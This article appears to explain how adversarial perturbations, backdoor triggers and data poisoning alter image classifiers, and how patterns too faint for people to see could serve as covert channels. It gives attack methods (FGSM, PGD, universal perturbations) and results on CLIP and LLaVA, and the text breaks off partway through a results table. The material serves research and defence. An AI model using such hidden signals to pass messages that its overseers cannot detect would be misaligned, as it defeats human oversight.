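# Image patterns that neural networks detect and people do not see, and their use as covert channels

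## Images as numbers, and what counts as a covert channel

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows, choosing from a fixed list such as dog, cat, truck and plane. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn their rules from large collections of labelled pictures. These networks respond to patterns that people do not notice. For example, shifting the brightness of thousands of pixels by a few levels can change the network's answer while the photograph still looks the same to a person. This is a security problem because anyone can try to use such changes to produce a wrong answer. Someone might also use such a pattern as a signal and send it through pictures that everyone can see.

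Two fields of research are relevant to that possibility. Adversarial machine learning studies attacks on systems that learn from data. Research on covert channels, which began with shared computers in the 1970s, studies how information can get past people who believe they control every route it could take.

### Pixels, scores and training

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three whole numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Each is an 8-bit value, meaning that it is stored as eight binary digits and can run from 0 to 255. An image 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common input size for classifiers, is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford course lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between this array and what a person sees in the image. If the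 image shows a cat, nothing in the array marks it as one, and all the pixels change when the camera moves.

Nobody has an obvious way to write down a rule for recognising cats from such numbers. Programmers instead choose a function f(x, W), where x is the image and W is a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The function returns one score for each class, and the highest score is the answer. In the simplest case the function multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. The lecture works this through for a tiny picture of four grey pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, plus a constant of 1.1:

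cat score = 0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8

The separate weights for "dog" and "ship" give scores of 437.9 and 60.75 (the slide shows 61.95 for ship because it omits that class's constant of −1.2), so the classifier labels the image "dog". Raising the fourth pixel by one level adds 2.0 to the cat score, while raising the third adds only 0.1, and a viewer can't tell from the picture that the fourth pixel matters more. A neural network stacks many layers of such weighted sums with a simple non-linear function between them, so its sensitivity to each pixel also depends on the rest of the image.

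Training is the search for good weights. It requires a loss, a number that is high when the scores are bad. The usual recipe turns scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their total. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 3.2 for "cat" and 5.1 and −1.7 for two other classes. The exponentials are about 24.5, 164 and 0.18, so the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 13 per cent. The loss for this picture is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 2.04; it would be near zero if the classifier were nearly certain of "cat". The loss of the whole classifier is the average over all N training pictures xᵢ with their labels yᵢ:

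L(W) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ, W), yᵢ)

The gradient of L lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. A training program moves each weight a small step in the direction opposite to the sign of its rate, computes the gradient again, and repeats this many thousands of times.

The same calculus works with the weights held fixed and the picture allowed to vary. It then gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value went up. Ordinary training doesn't use these rates, but an attacker can use them to find which small changes to the picture would damage the answer most.

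### The size of a change

Researchers call the set of changes added to an image x a perturbation and write it as δ, so the altered image is x + δ. They most commonly measure the perturbation's size by the largest change to any single value, but they also use the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or the number of values changed. The perturbation budget, ε, is the limit on this size that an experimenter sets in advance. Because programs usually rescale pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1 before passing them to a network, researchers write ε as a fraction with 255 as the denominator.

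Suppose an orange pixel has red 200, green 120 and blue 40. A budget of ε = 1/255, about 0.4 per cent of the full range, lets each value change by at most one level, so red can range from 199 to 201. With ε = 8/255, about 3.1 per cent of the full range, red can range from 192 to 208, green from 112 to 128 and blue from 32 to 48. All 150,528 values in the image can change by the full budget at once, each either up or down.

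The measures can rank the same changes in opposite orders, as simple arithmetic on a 224 × 224 image shows:

| Change to the image | Largest change to one value | Euclidean length | Values changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by one level | 1/255 | 1.52 | 150,528 |
| Every value moves by eight levels | 8/255 | 12.17 | 150,528 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 255/255 | 1.73 | 3 |

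Turning one black pixel white is a slightly larger change than moving every value in the picture by one level when measured by Euclidean length, but 255 times larger when measured by the largest change to any single value.

None of these figures measures how visible a change is. Li and colleagues show this with three altered copies of one photograph. One is partly covered, one is shifted by a single pixel, and one is tinted. All three are the same pixel distance from the original, yet a viewer would spot the covered copy at once and could easily miss the shift. A small ε therefore describes only the size of the numerical change, and only tests on people can show whether they see it.

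### Before training and after it

An attacker can act while a model is being trained or after it is deployed. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes these two stages. At deployment the weights are fixed, so the attacker can only alter the model's inputs. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly at this stage so that the model misclassifies it.

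Attacks during training are called poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies some of the training examples, and training fits the model's weights to these along with the rest. An attacker with access to the weights can also change them directly. Some attackers want to ruin the model altogether, which Vassilev and colleagues note usually shows up in the ordinary performance figures. Others want wrong answers on a few inputs they chose beforehand.

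A backdoor is more flexible than either. It is a learned rule that makes the model give a chosen output when a particular signal, called the trigger, is present and behave normally otherwise. In the NIST report's example, the trigger is a square of white pixels, and the attacker poisons the training data so that the model assigns the attacker's label to any image containing the square. The trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, or ordinary images would activate the backdoor and expose it.

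Of the attacks on predictive models that Vassilev and colleagues survey, only backdoors need control over both the training data and the later inputs, although someone who controls the training code can plant one too. This double requirement makes a backdoor resemble communication, because the attacker sets up a code by poisoning the training data and later sends a message in that code by adding the trigger to an input.

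*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual notation, in which T(x; τ) is the image x after the attacker has applied a trigger with settings τ. The settings might be the position and content of a patch, the strength with which a pattern is blended into the picture, or the parameters of a program that makes a different trigger for each image. Adding a fixed δ is one case of this. The attacker applies the trigger to some of the N training images and pairs each with a label. If the label is the attacker's target whatever the picture shows, the poisoning is dirty-label, and a person checking the data could notice a dog labeled "ship". If every altered image keeps a label that a person would call correct, the poisoning is clean-label.

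The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, has 50,000 training pictures, so 500 poisoned ones make a rate of 1 per cent. Two further figures describe the result:

clean accuracy = Pr[f(x) = y]

attack success rate = Pr[f(T(x; τ)) = target label]

Both probabilities are measured on test images not used in training. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the model classifies correctly, and the attack success rate is the share of images with the trigger that the model gives the attacker's label. A buyer who tests the model on unaltered images measures only clean accuracy. If the poisoning does not change clean accuracy, this test will not reveal the attack, even when the attack success rate is close to 100 per cent.

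Abbasi and colleagues' definition of the attack success rate includes test images that already belong to the target class. With ten equally common classes, an accurate model with no backdoor would therefore score about 10 per cent, so a rate near that level is no evidence that a trigger works.

### Covert channels

The term "covert channel" comes from Lampson (1973), *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Forbidding the program to write files or send messages is not enough. It could encode a few bits in the bill for its services, since the owner must receive a copy. It could also vary how heavily it loads the machine, while a second program measures the changes in speed. Lampson used "covert" only for channels of this last kind, which are "not intended for information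 transfer at all".

That load signal is noisy because other programs also slow the machine. Lampson observed that a suitable encoding can still get the information through however small the effect is, as long as it is not zero, though the data rate may be very low. The same argument should apply to faint changes in pixel values, so they could still carry a message, though perhaps only a short one.

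A message hidden in a photograph would not have been covert in the 1973 sense, because pictures exist to carry information and so, like the bill, are among the channels Lampson called legitimate. Security specialists now count stored data among the possible covert channels, and they often call the misuse of a legitimate medium information hiding. NIST's glossary entry for *covert storage channel* requires only that one party signal to another by writing to a storage location that the other later reads, and an image file on a public website fits that description. For images, it is useful to define a covert channel broadly, as a way of passing information through a medium whose observers do not know the information is there. In a side channel, by contrast, an attacker infers a secret from something like a computer's power consumption, and nobody is sending anything on purpose.

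A covert channel has a sender, a carrier, a receiver and an observer who is unaware of the signal. With a backdoored classifier, the sender is the attacker who presents an image containing the trigger, the carrier is the image, and the receiver is the classifier. The unaware observers are the people who operate the classifier or look at the image. People who inspect the training data may also be observers, and they could spot the poisoned images before the model is trained. One trigger, present or absent, conveys one bit. An attacker who planted 15 triggers with 15 different effects would have 16 possible signals, counting the absence of a trigger, and could therefore send four bits per image.

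The other case is a message hidden in an image for a decoder. The sender's program writes a string of bits into small changes of the pixel values, and the receiver's matching program reads them out. Any other person or program that handles or scans the file is an observer. The decoder is built for this purpose, so nobody has to poison anything, and the message can be much longer than a few bits. But the sender and receiver must share the decoder beforehand, whereas a backdoor attacker turns someone else's model into the receiver.

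An ordinary adversarial example is not quite a channel in this sense. It has an attacker and a carrier, and it causes the classifier to mislabel the picture, but no one has prepared the classifier to attach a meaning to the pattern.

An invisible pattern works as a covert channel only if the receiver detects the signal, people do not, and the signal survives any changes to the image along the way. For a backdoor, the attack success rate measures detection; for a hidden message, the share of bits that the decoder recovers correctly does. The receiver must also not respond when there is no signal, which is one reason to read an attack success rate together with the clean accuracy. Whether people detect the signal is harder to establish, because it depends on who is looking, for how long, and whether they have the original image to compare.

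Survival is the easiest condition for a laboratory test to skip. Websites resize and recompress pictures, and users crop them or take screenshots. Even saving a picture as an 8-bit file does some damage, because the file stores only whole levels and the calculations that produce a perturbation often yield fractions of a level. A change of 0.3 of a level to a stored value rounds away, and the smallest change the file can hold is one level, or 1/255 of the full range. Making a signal stronger usually helps it survive but also makes it easier to see. A pattern tested only for detection may therefore fail when people look at it closely or a website recompresses the file.

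## How a change too small to see alters a classifier's answer

### The discovery

In 2013 neural networks had recently become the most accurate programs for recognising objects in photographs. Researchers generally assumed that a network that labelled a photograph correctly would also label near-copies correctly, since a picture of a bus is still a picture of a bus after a tiny change. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested this assumption by searching for the smallest change to a photograph that would make a network mislabel it.

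They set up the search as an optimisation problem. Take an image x, with values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l. The task is to find the perturbation δ that

minimises ‖δ‖₂, such that the network gives x + δ the label l and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

where ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Solving this exactly is too hard for a neural network, so they minimised a substitute:

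c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l)

The first term penalises large changes, and the second falls as the network's answer moves towards l. Szegedy and colleagues used a standard optimisation program to adjust the pixel values to reduce the sum, and searched for a value of the constant c that produced the wrong label with only a small change.

The search succeeded on every image and every network tested. One of the networks was AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the randomly picked examples, AlexNet labels every altered photograph "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 levels on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

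Random changes do far less damage, because the direction of a change matters much more than its size. On MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced one network's accuracy to zero with an average distortion of 0.063. When they instead added random noise about 16 times as strong, people could hardly read the digits, but 51 per cent were still classified correctly.

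Security researchers had used the same kind of search to study how easily an attacker could get a malicious file past a classifier. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, describes a method that lowers the classifier's "malicious" score by following the gradient with respect to the input, while keeping the input within a fixed distance of the original. In a demonstration on MNIST, the researchers altered a 3 until a linear classifier classified it as a 7, though it looked only faintly like one. They also attacked a detector of malicious PDF files that counts keywords. They could only add keywords, because removing them might break the file, but 5 to 10 additions were enough to get almost any malicious file past a linear classifier.

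Neural networks at first seemed to resist this attack better, because their scores hardly changed around many malicious files and so the gradient gave the attack no direction to follow. Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards known harmless ones, and the attack then succeeded much more often. A network may withstand an attack only because the attack is weak, which makes many later robustness figures hard to interpret.

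At first, nobody knew why such changes existed. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets, spread among ordinary images as densely as the rational numbers among the reals, but so improbable that a test set almost never contains one. They also calculated upper bounds on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers could magnify a change. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. They therefore allow a tiny change to grow a lot as it passes through the layers, but they don't show that any particular change does.

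### One step along the gradient

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave too much like linear functions. They rejected the idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets, and used their own explanation to derive a much faster attack.

Write gᵢ for the rate at which the loss rises as the i-th pixel value rises. For a small perturbation, calculus gives the approximation

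L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible, but no δᵢ may exceed the perturbation budget ε in either direction. Each term can be maximised separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is to raise the value by ε; if gᵢ is negative, the best choice is to lower it by ε. In both cases the term contributes ε|gᵢ|. The attacked image is therefore

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

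where ∇L is the list of all the rates gᵢ and sign replaces each one by +1 or −1 (or 0 if the rate is zero). Suppose an image had only three values, with rates 0.5, −0.02 and 1.3. The attack would raise the first, lower the second and raise the third, all by ε, and the predicted rise in the loss would be 1.82ε. The second value contributes almost nothing, but changing it uses up none of the budget for the others, because the limit applies to each value separately.

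This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient calculation per image, whereas the earlier search needed many. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label computes the loss for that label instead and subtracts the signs to lower it.

In the best-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues applied the method to a photograph of a panda, and GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, changed its answer from "panda" to "gibbon". They used an ε of 0.007 on GoogLeNet's input scale, which they equate with the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, reproduces the figure with both labels.

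The panda is a single picture, and most of the error rates that Goodfellow and colleagues report come from much larger changes. On MNIST they used ε = 0.25, or about 64 brightness levels. A simple linear classifier then misclassified 99.9 per cent of the test images, and a deeper network misclassified 89.4 per cent, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1 on rescaled pixel values, a third network got 87.15 per cent wrong. A change of 64 levels is easy to see, but they justify it on the grounds that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the digits easily. These results show that the gradient can be used to find damaging directions with little computation, but they aren't evidence about invisible changes.

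### Why small changes add up

For example, suppose a linear classifier takes color images of 224 × 224 pixels, which have 150,528 values, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. If each value changes by one brightness level (ε = 1/255), each change moves the score by 0.01/255, or about 0.00004.

If the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, all the effects add up:

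150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the signs are random instead, most of the effects cancel. The typical size of what is left grows only with the square root of the number of values:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

Both perturbations change every value by exactly one level, but the aligned one is about 388 times as effective as the random one, a factor equal to the square root of 150,528.

Suppose a classifier has only two classes, "cat" and "dog", and the score is the lead of "cat" over "dog". A lead of 3 gives "cat" a probability of about 95 per cent. The aligned perturbation shifts the score by 5.9, which turns the lead into a deficit of 2.9 and lowers the probability of "cat" to about 5 per cent. The random perturbation leaves the probability at about 95 per cent. Random changes would typically have to be 388 levels in size to match the effect of the aligned perturbation, but a pixel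 value can change by at most 255 levels.

Goodfellow and colleagues call this effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking material. A linear classifier responds to whatever pattern in the picture lines up with its weights, even if other patterns are much stronger. A person has no access to the weights and sees at most a faint grain.

The same arithmetic suggests that larger images should be easier to attack, though how much easier depends on the weights. If the weights stayed the same size, the effect of an aligned perturbation would grow in proportion to the number of inputs. But networks with more inputs usually start training with smaller weights. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard designs at the start of training, the summed size of the gradient grows only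 with the square root of the number of inputs. A 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so on this account it is 7 times as vulnerable. The paper also reports that vulnerability in trained networks closely follows the average size of the gradient. This is evidence that the linear explanation accounts for much of the vulnerability.

Goodfellow and colleagues also found direct evidence for this. They shifted an MNIST image by varying amounts, ε, along its gradient-sign direction and recorded the network's ten class scores. The scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answer held over a wide range of ε. If wrong answers occurred only in scattered pockets, the network's answer would have kept switching back and forth.

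For deep networks, though, the calculation is only approximate. Their layers contain units that switch on and off as the input changes, so the gradient at the original image becomes less reliable farther from that image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found damaging perturbations that point partly against the original gradient, although the linear formula predicts that these should lower the loss. They also found that the match between successful perturbations and the gradient weakened as the budget grew.

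The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the fast gradient sign method produced error rates of about 63 to 69 per cent on ImageNet for budgets from 2 to 32 levels. Making the budget sixteen times as large barely changed the error rate, probably because a single long step goes well past the region where the gradient is accurate.

### Many small steps

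The remedy is to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each one. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner note that the fast gradient sign method was designed for speed, not to find the best perturbation, and they credit Kurakin and colleagues with the multi-step version. Mądry and colleagues studied that version closely under the name projected gradient descent (PGD), and it has since become the standard test.

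The attack begins at a random point within the budget around the original image x. It then repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇L(xₜ)))

Here xₜ is the image after t steps and α is the step size, which is smaller than ε. The symbol Π stands for projection. If any value has moved more than ε from its original, projection puts it back at the limit. It also keeps every value within the valid range for a pixel.

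The orange pixel's green value of 120 can again range from 112 to 128 under a budget of 8 levels. With a step size of 2 and a random start at 123, three steps with a positive gradient take the value to 125, then 127, then 129, which projection cuts back to 128. The other pixels have also changed by then, so the gradient for this value may have turned negative. If it has, the next step lowers the value to 126. The fast gradient sign method would have moved the value from 120 to 128 in one step and stopped.

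An attack that takes more steps can reduce accuracy much further, so testing a network with only a one-step attack can make it look safer than it is. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) reports results for both the one-step attack and PGD on ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network with about 198 million weights, using images that it originally classified with 100 per cent accuracy. The one-step attack reduced accuracy to 89.4 per cent, and PGD reduced it to 8.4 per cent.

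*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) tests 40 image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. It splits each PGD perturbation into a part along the original gradient and a part at right angles to it. PGD did more damage than a single-step attack did, and most of the extra damage came from the part at right angles. The linear argument therefore explains why small changes can have a large effect, but it leaves out much of what the strongest perturbations do in a deep network.

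PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst possible perturbation either. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and the final values were all close together. From these experiments, they concluded that PGD is about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients, though they accept that there might be isolated, much worse perturbations that gradient-based attacks don't find.

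The restarts also ended at very different perturbations, typically nearly 90 degrees apart. An attacker, or somebody who wants to send signals, can therefore choose among many distinct patterns that work about equally well on one image, but must still compute each pattern for a particular image.

### One pattern for most pictures

A pattern that works on only one picture is awkward as a signal, because the sender must use the network's gradient to compute a different pattern for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker can compute a single perturbation that changes a network's answer on most images.

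Their program starts with an empty pattern v and goes through a set of images one at a time. If adding v already changes the network's answer for an image, the program moves on. Otherwise, it finds the smallest extra change that would push the image over the boundary into another class, adds that change to v, and shrinks v if it exceeds the budget. It goes through the set repeatedly until v changes the answer on a chosen share of the images.

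Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed patterns from 10,000 ImageNet training images, changing each pixel value by at most 10 brightness levels, and tested them on 50,000 other images. The fooling rate is the share of images for which the pattern changes the network's answer, whether or not the original answer was right. The table lists each pattern's fooling rate on the network it was made for and on five others.

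| Network used to compute the pattern | Fooling rate on that network | Range on the five other networks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

Random patterns are much weaker here too. In a comparison on CaffeNet that limited the Euclidean length instead, the computed pattern changed 85 per cent of the answers and a random one of equal length changed about 10 per cent. The attacker also needs little data, since a pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one for each ImageNet class, changed GoogLeNet's answer on more than 30 per cent of new pictures.

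Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues propose a geometrical explanation. They computed the shortest route from each of many images into another class, and found that most of these routes lay close to a small set of shared directions. This would explain why a single pattern can work on many images. A random mixture of the 100 most important directions changed the classifier's answer on nearly 38 per cent of new images, almost four times the rate of an ordinary random pattern.

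The sender in a covert channel can compute the pattern once and then add it to any photograph without consulting the network again, so they can choose a photograph unlikely to arouse suspicion. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also obtained five nearly unrelated patterns for GoogLeNet by shuffling the images used to compute them, so in principle a sender could use different patterns for different messages.

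The result is much less useful to a receiver. The program is designed only to change the classifier's answer and can't control what the new answer will be. Most of the altered images ended up in a few "dominant" classes, which emerged from the calculation without anyone choosing them. If one of those labels were otherwise rare, a receiver who saw it might infer that the pattern was present, but a receiver who sees only an ordinary label can't tell whether the picture was altered. A backdoor avoids this problem because the attacker chooses the label in advance.

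The patterns are also hard to remove by retraining. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F further on images altered with a set of ten such patterns, then computed a new pattern for the retrained network. The new pattern still had a fooling rate of 76.2 per cent, and repeating the process brought no improvement.

### From one network to another

The last column of the table shows that a perturbation made for one network often works on another. Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed this effect, called transfer, in 2013. An attacker who can't see inside the target may therefore be able to design the perturbation on a surrogate model, which the attacker controls. Biggio and colleagues had tried this on their PDF detectors. They trained surrogates on only 100 files, labelled by the detector under attack, and succeeded almost as often as when they knew the detector itself.

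Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer more strictly by splitting the MNIST training images into two halves and training a network of the same design on each. They then computed perturbations against the first network. These fooled the first network every time but the second on only 5.9 per cent of images, compared with 2.4 per cent for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the perturbations by more than half, to an average distortion of 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43 per cent, while random noise of that size produced only 2.7 per cent. So the two networks were vulnerable to some of the same perturbations although they were trained on different images, but fooling the second network more often required a larger and more visible change.

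For signalling, it also matters whether different networks make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed MNIST digits to fool a deep network, then tested a linear classifier on the perturbed images. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. A third, deliberately non-linear classifier agreed with the deep network in 54.3 per cent of such cases. This agreement is far above chance, probably because networks trained for the same task rely on similar patterns in the data.

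Perturbations also transfer to recent models of quite different design. In *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, perturbations computed on ConvNeXt disrupted ImageBind, an encoder released in 2023 that handles images together with other kinds of data. ImageBind normally places pictures of the same class close together, but after the attack its output no longer separated the ten classes. However, the attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels, far more than most studies of invisible changes allow.

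### How vulnerable current models are

Many of the networks in these early experiments are now obsolete. Current systems often use vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. They also often start with a large encoder that someone else has trained. One of the most widely used is CLIP, which learned from pictures and captions collected from the web. CLIP can classify pictures without further training if a program compares its output for a picture with its output for phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest phrase.

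Without special defences, these models can fail completely. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) tests ordinary CLIP, with 16 × 16 pixel patches, on eight collections of images. On unaltered pictures, its accuracy averaged 61.4 per cent and reached 94 per cent on the easiest collection. PGD, run for 100 steps with a budget of 4/255, reduced accuracy to 0.0 per cent on all eight.

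Smaller budgets also cause errors. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) describes ordinary CLIP as having limited robustness even at 1/255. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) tested larger versions of CLIP on ImageNet at 2/255, and only those with specially trained image encoders were robust. Systems built on CLIP's encoders are also vulnerable. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a budget of 4/255 cut the average caption score of LLaVA, a model that describes pictures in words, from 100.3 to 9.6.

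In some studies, the attack appears to do less damage. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that an undefended vision transformer has 21 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 steps of PGD and 23 per cent after 100 steps. A longer attack should do at least as much damage as a shorter one if nothing else changes, so these figures probably depend as much on the attack's settings as on the model. They are better treated as upper limits on the model's accuracy against a stronger attack.

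The same kinds of encoder still work well on pictures with much more obvious damage. According to *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), an effect like looking through rough glass lowered a larger CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy by 9.4 per cent. A frost effect lowered the accuracy of DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without labels, by 3.3 per cent on photographs of food. Good performance on blurred or frosted pictures is therefore weak evidence of how an encoder will perform against perturbations that an attacker has computed.

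In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) measured how often changing a picture turned a right answer into a wrong one, using 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much training data lowered this rate by about 3 percentage points, and a model ten times as large lowered it by about 13. But the changes were visible, such as coloured shapes laid over the picture, and were made without any information about the model. The results therefore can't show that scale helps against small computed perturbations, and CLIP's score of zero gives little reason to expect that more data alone will be enough.

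The attacks that caused these failures in CLIP and LLaVA compute gradients through the model, so the attacker needs its weights. Anyone can download the weights of CLIP and DINOv2. To attack a private model, an attacker would have to craft the image on a different model or query the private one repeatedly, and both methods are less certain to work.

Developers can train networks to resist small perturbations, though this somewhat reduces accuracy on unaltered images. But many products reuse an existing encoder without changing its weights. *Dithering Defense* (2026) gives the example of PaliGemma, which answers questions about pictures using a fixed encoder called SigLIP. Making SigLIP resistant would mean retraining the whole system. An attacker can study the public copy of an unprotected encoder and design patterns that may affect every product that uses it.

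## What the network is responding to

The linear argument explains how tiny changes add up to a wrong answer, but not why training produces weights that respond to patterns people overlook. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many of these patterns are real regularities in photographs, which a network learns because they help it classify ordinary pictures correctly. The competing explanation is that such weights are defects, caused by too little data or a poor training method, which better engineering will remove.

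Networks trained on similar pictures can learn the same regularity, so a sender could use it to signal to a network they had never examined. A signal that relies on a defect may work only on the network that has the defect.

### Features that predict, and features that break

Ilyas and colleagues begin with a task that has two classes, whose labels y are +1 and −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. Writing E for the average over the data, they call a feature useful if

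E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

and robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst perturbation δ that the budget allows:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label in ordinary pictures, but a small perturbation can reverse the prediction. It meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero and fails the second even at γ = 0.

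For example, a picture the size of those in CIFAR-10 holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Suppose that half of the values tend to be one brightness level higher than average in cats and one level lower in dogs, and the other half do the opposite. Each value also varies at random, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of 50 levels. Nobody could see a shift of one level under so much variation. But a classifier that adds up all the values with the right signs gets a signal of 3,072 against noise of about 50 × √3,072 ≈ 2,771, and is right about 87 per cent of the time. The feature's correlation with the label is 0.74. With a budget of 2/255, an attacker can push every value two levels the other way, which leaves it shifted one level towards the wrong class. The accuracy falls to 13 per cent and the correlation becomes −0.74. If the original shift had been 20 levels, the same attack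 would have left 18 and changed almost no answers.

Pixels in real photographs are far from independent, so such a pattern would arise less easily than in the example. The example still shows that one pattern can be reliable, invisible and fragile at once.

Ordinary training does not discourage these patterns, since any feature that helps to predict the label lowers the loss, and it may even favour them. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a model in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. If the measurements are independent, the best classifier weights each one by its class average divided by its variance. Suppose measurement A averages +10 for cats and −10 for dogs, with a variance of 100, and measurement B averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a variance of 0.0025. The weights are then 0.1 for A and 40 for B. An average cat scores 0.1 × 10 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. Lowering B by 0.2 reduces the score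 to −3, so the classifier labels the cat a dog. In this model, the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two measures of distance. A change of 0.2 is tiny by the attacker's measure but equals four standard deviations of B.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objected that the definition of non-robust features is vacuous. For every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that gives the same values on all the data and differs only on other inputs, so any dataset has non-robust features under this definition. The objection seems right about the formulas, so the case for non-robust features rests on the experiments.

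### Filtering the patterns out of the data

If fragile patterns in the pictures cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training data should produce a sturdier network. Nobody can list the patterns and delete them one at a time, so Ilyas and colleagues used a network to do the filtering. They started with one that had gone through adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images so that the network resists them. For each training picture x they took an unrelated picture x₀ and adjusted its pixels to

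minimise ‖g(xᵣ) − g(x)‖₂, starting from x₀

where g is the list of numbers in the network's second-to-last layer and xᵣ is the adjusted picture. They gave xᵣ the label of x. Since they had chosen x₀ without regard to that label, whatever remained of x₀ could not help to predict it. The useful information left in the "robustified" set was, roughly, what the robust network measures.

They then trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way. It classified untouched test pictures well and showed considerable resistance to perturbations, although it had never trained on a perturbed image. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. The adjusted pictures looked mostly like x₀, and a network trained on them was accurate but had almost no resistance. Both results held when the new network had a different architecture from the filtering network,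 which rules out simple copying of weights.

The resistance looks smaller under stronger attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the robustified CIFAR-10 set, trained networks on it, and tested them against AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. In one test with a perturbation budget of 4/255, accuracy was 14.4 per cent under PGD and 12.4 per cent under AutoAttack. Both are far below what adversarial training achieves, so changing the data alone removes only part of the vulnerability.

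### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

The better-known experiment keeps the fragile patterns and makes everything else useless or misleading. Ilyas and colleagues took each training picture, chose a target class, and altered the picture slightly so that an ordinary trained network classified it as the target. They then gave the altered picture the target's label, so a picture that still looked exactly like a dog might be labelled "truck". They built one version of the training set with random targets and another with a fixed permutation of the classes, in which, for example, every dog becomes a truck and every truck a frog. They trained a new network from scratch on these altered pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

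| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
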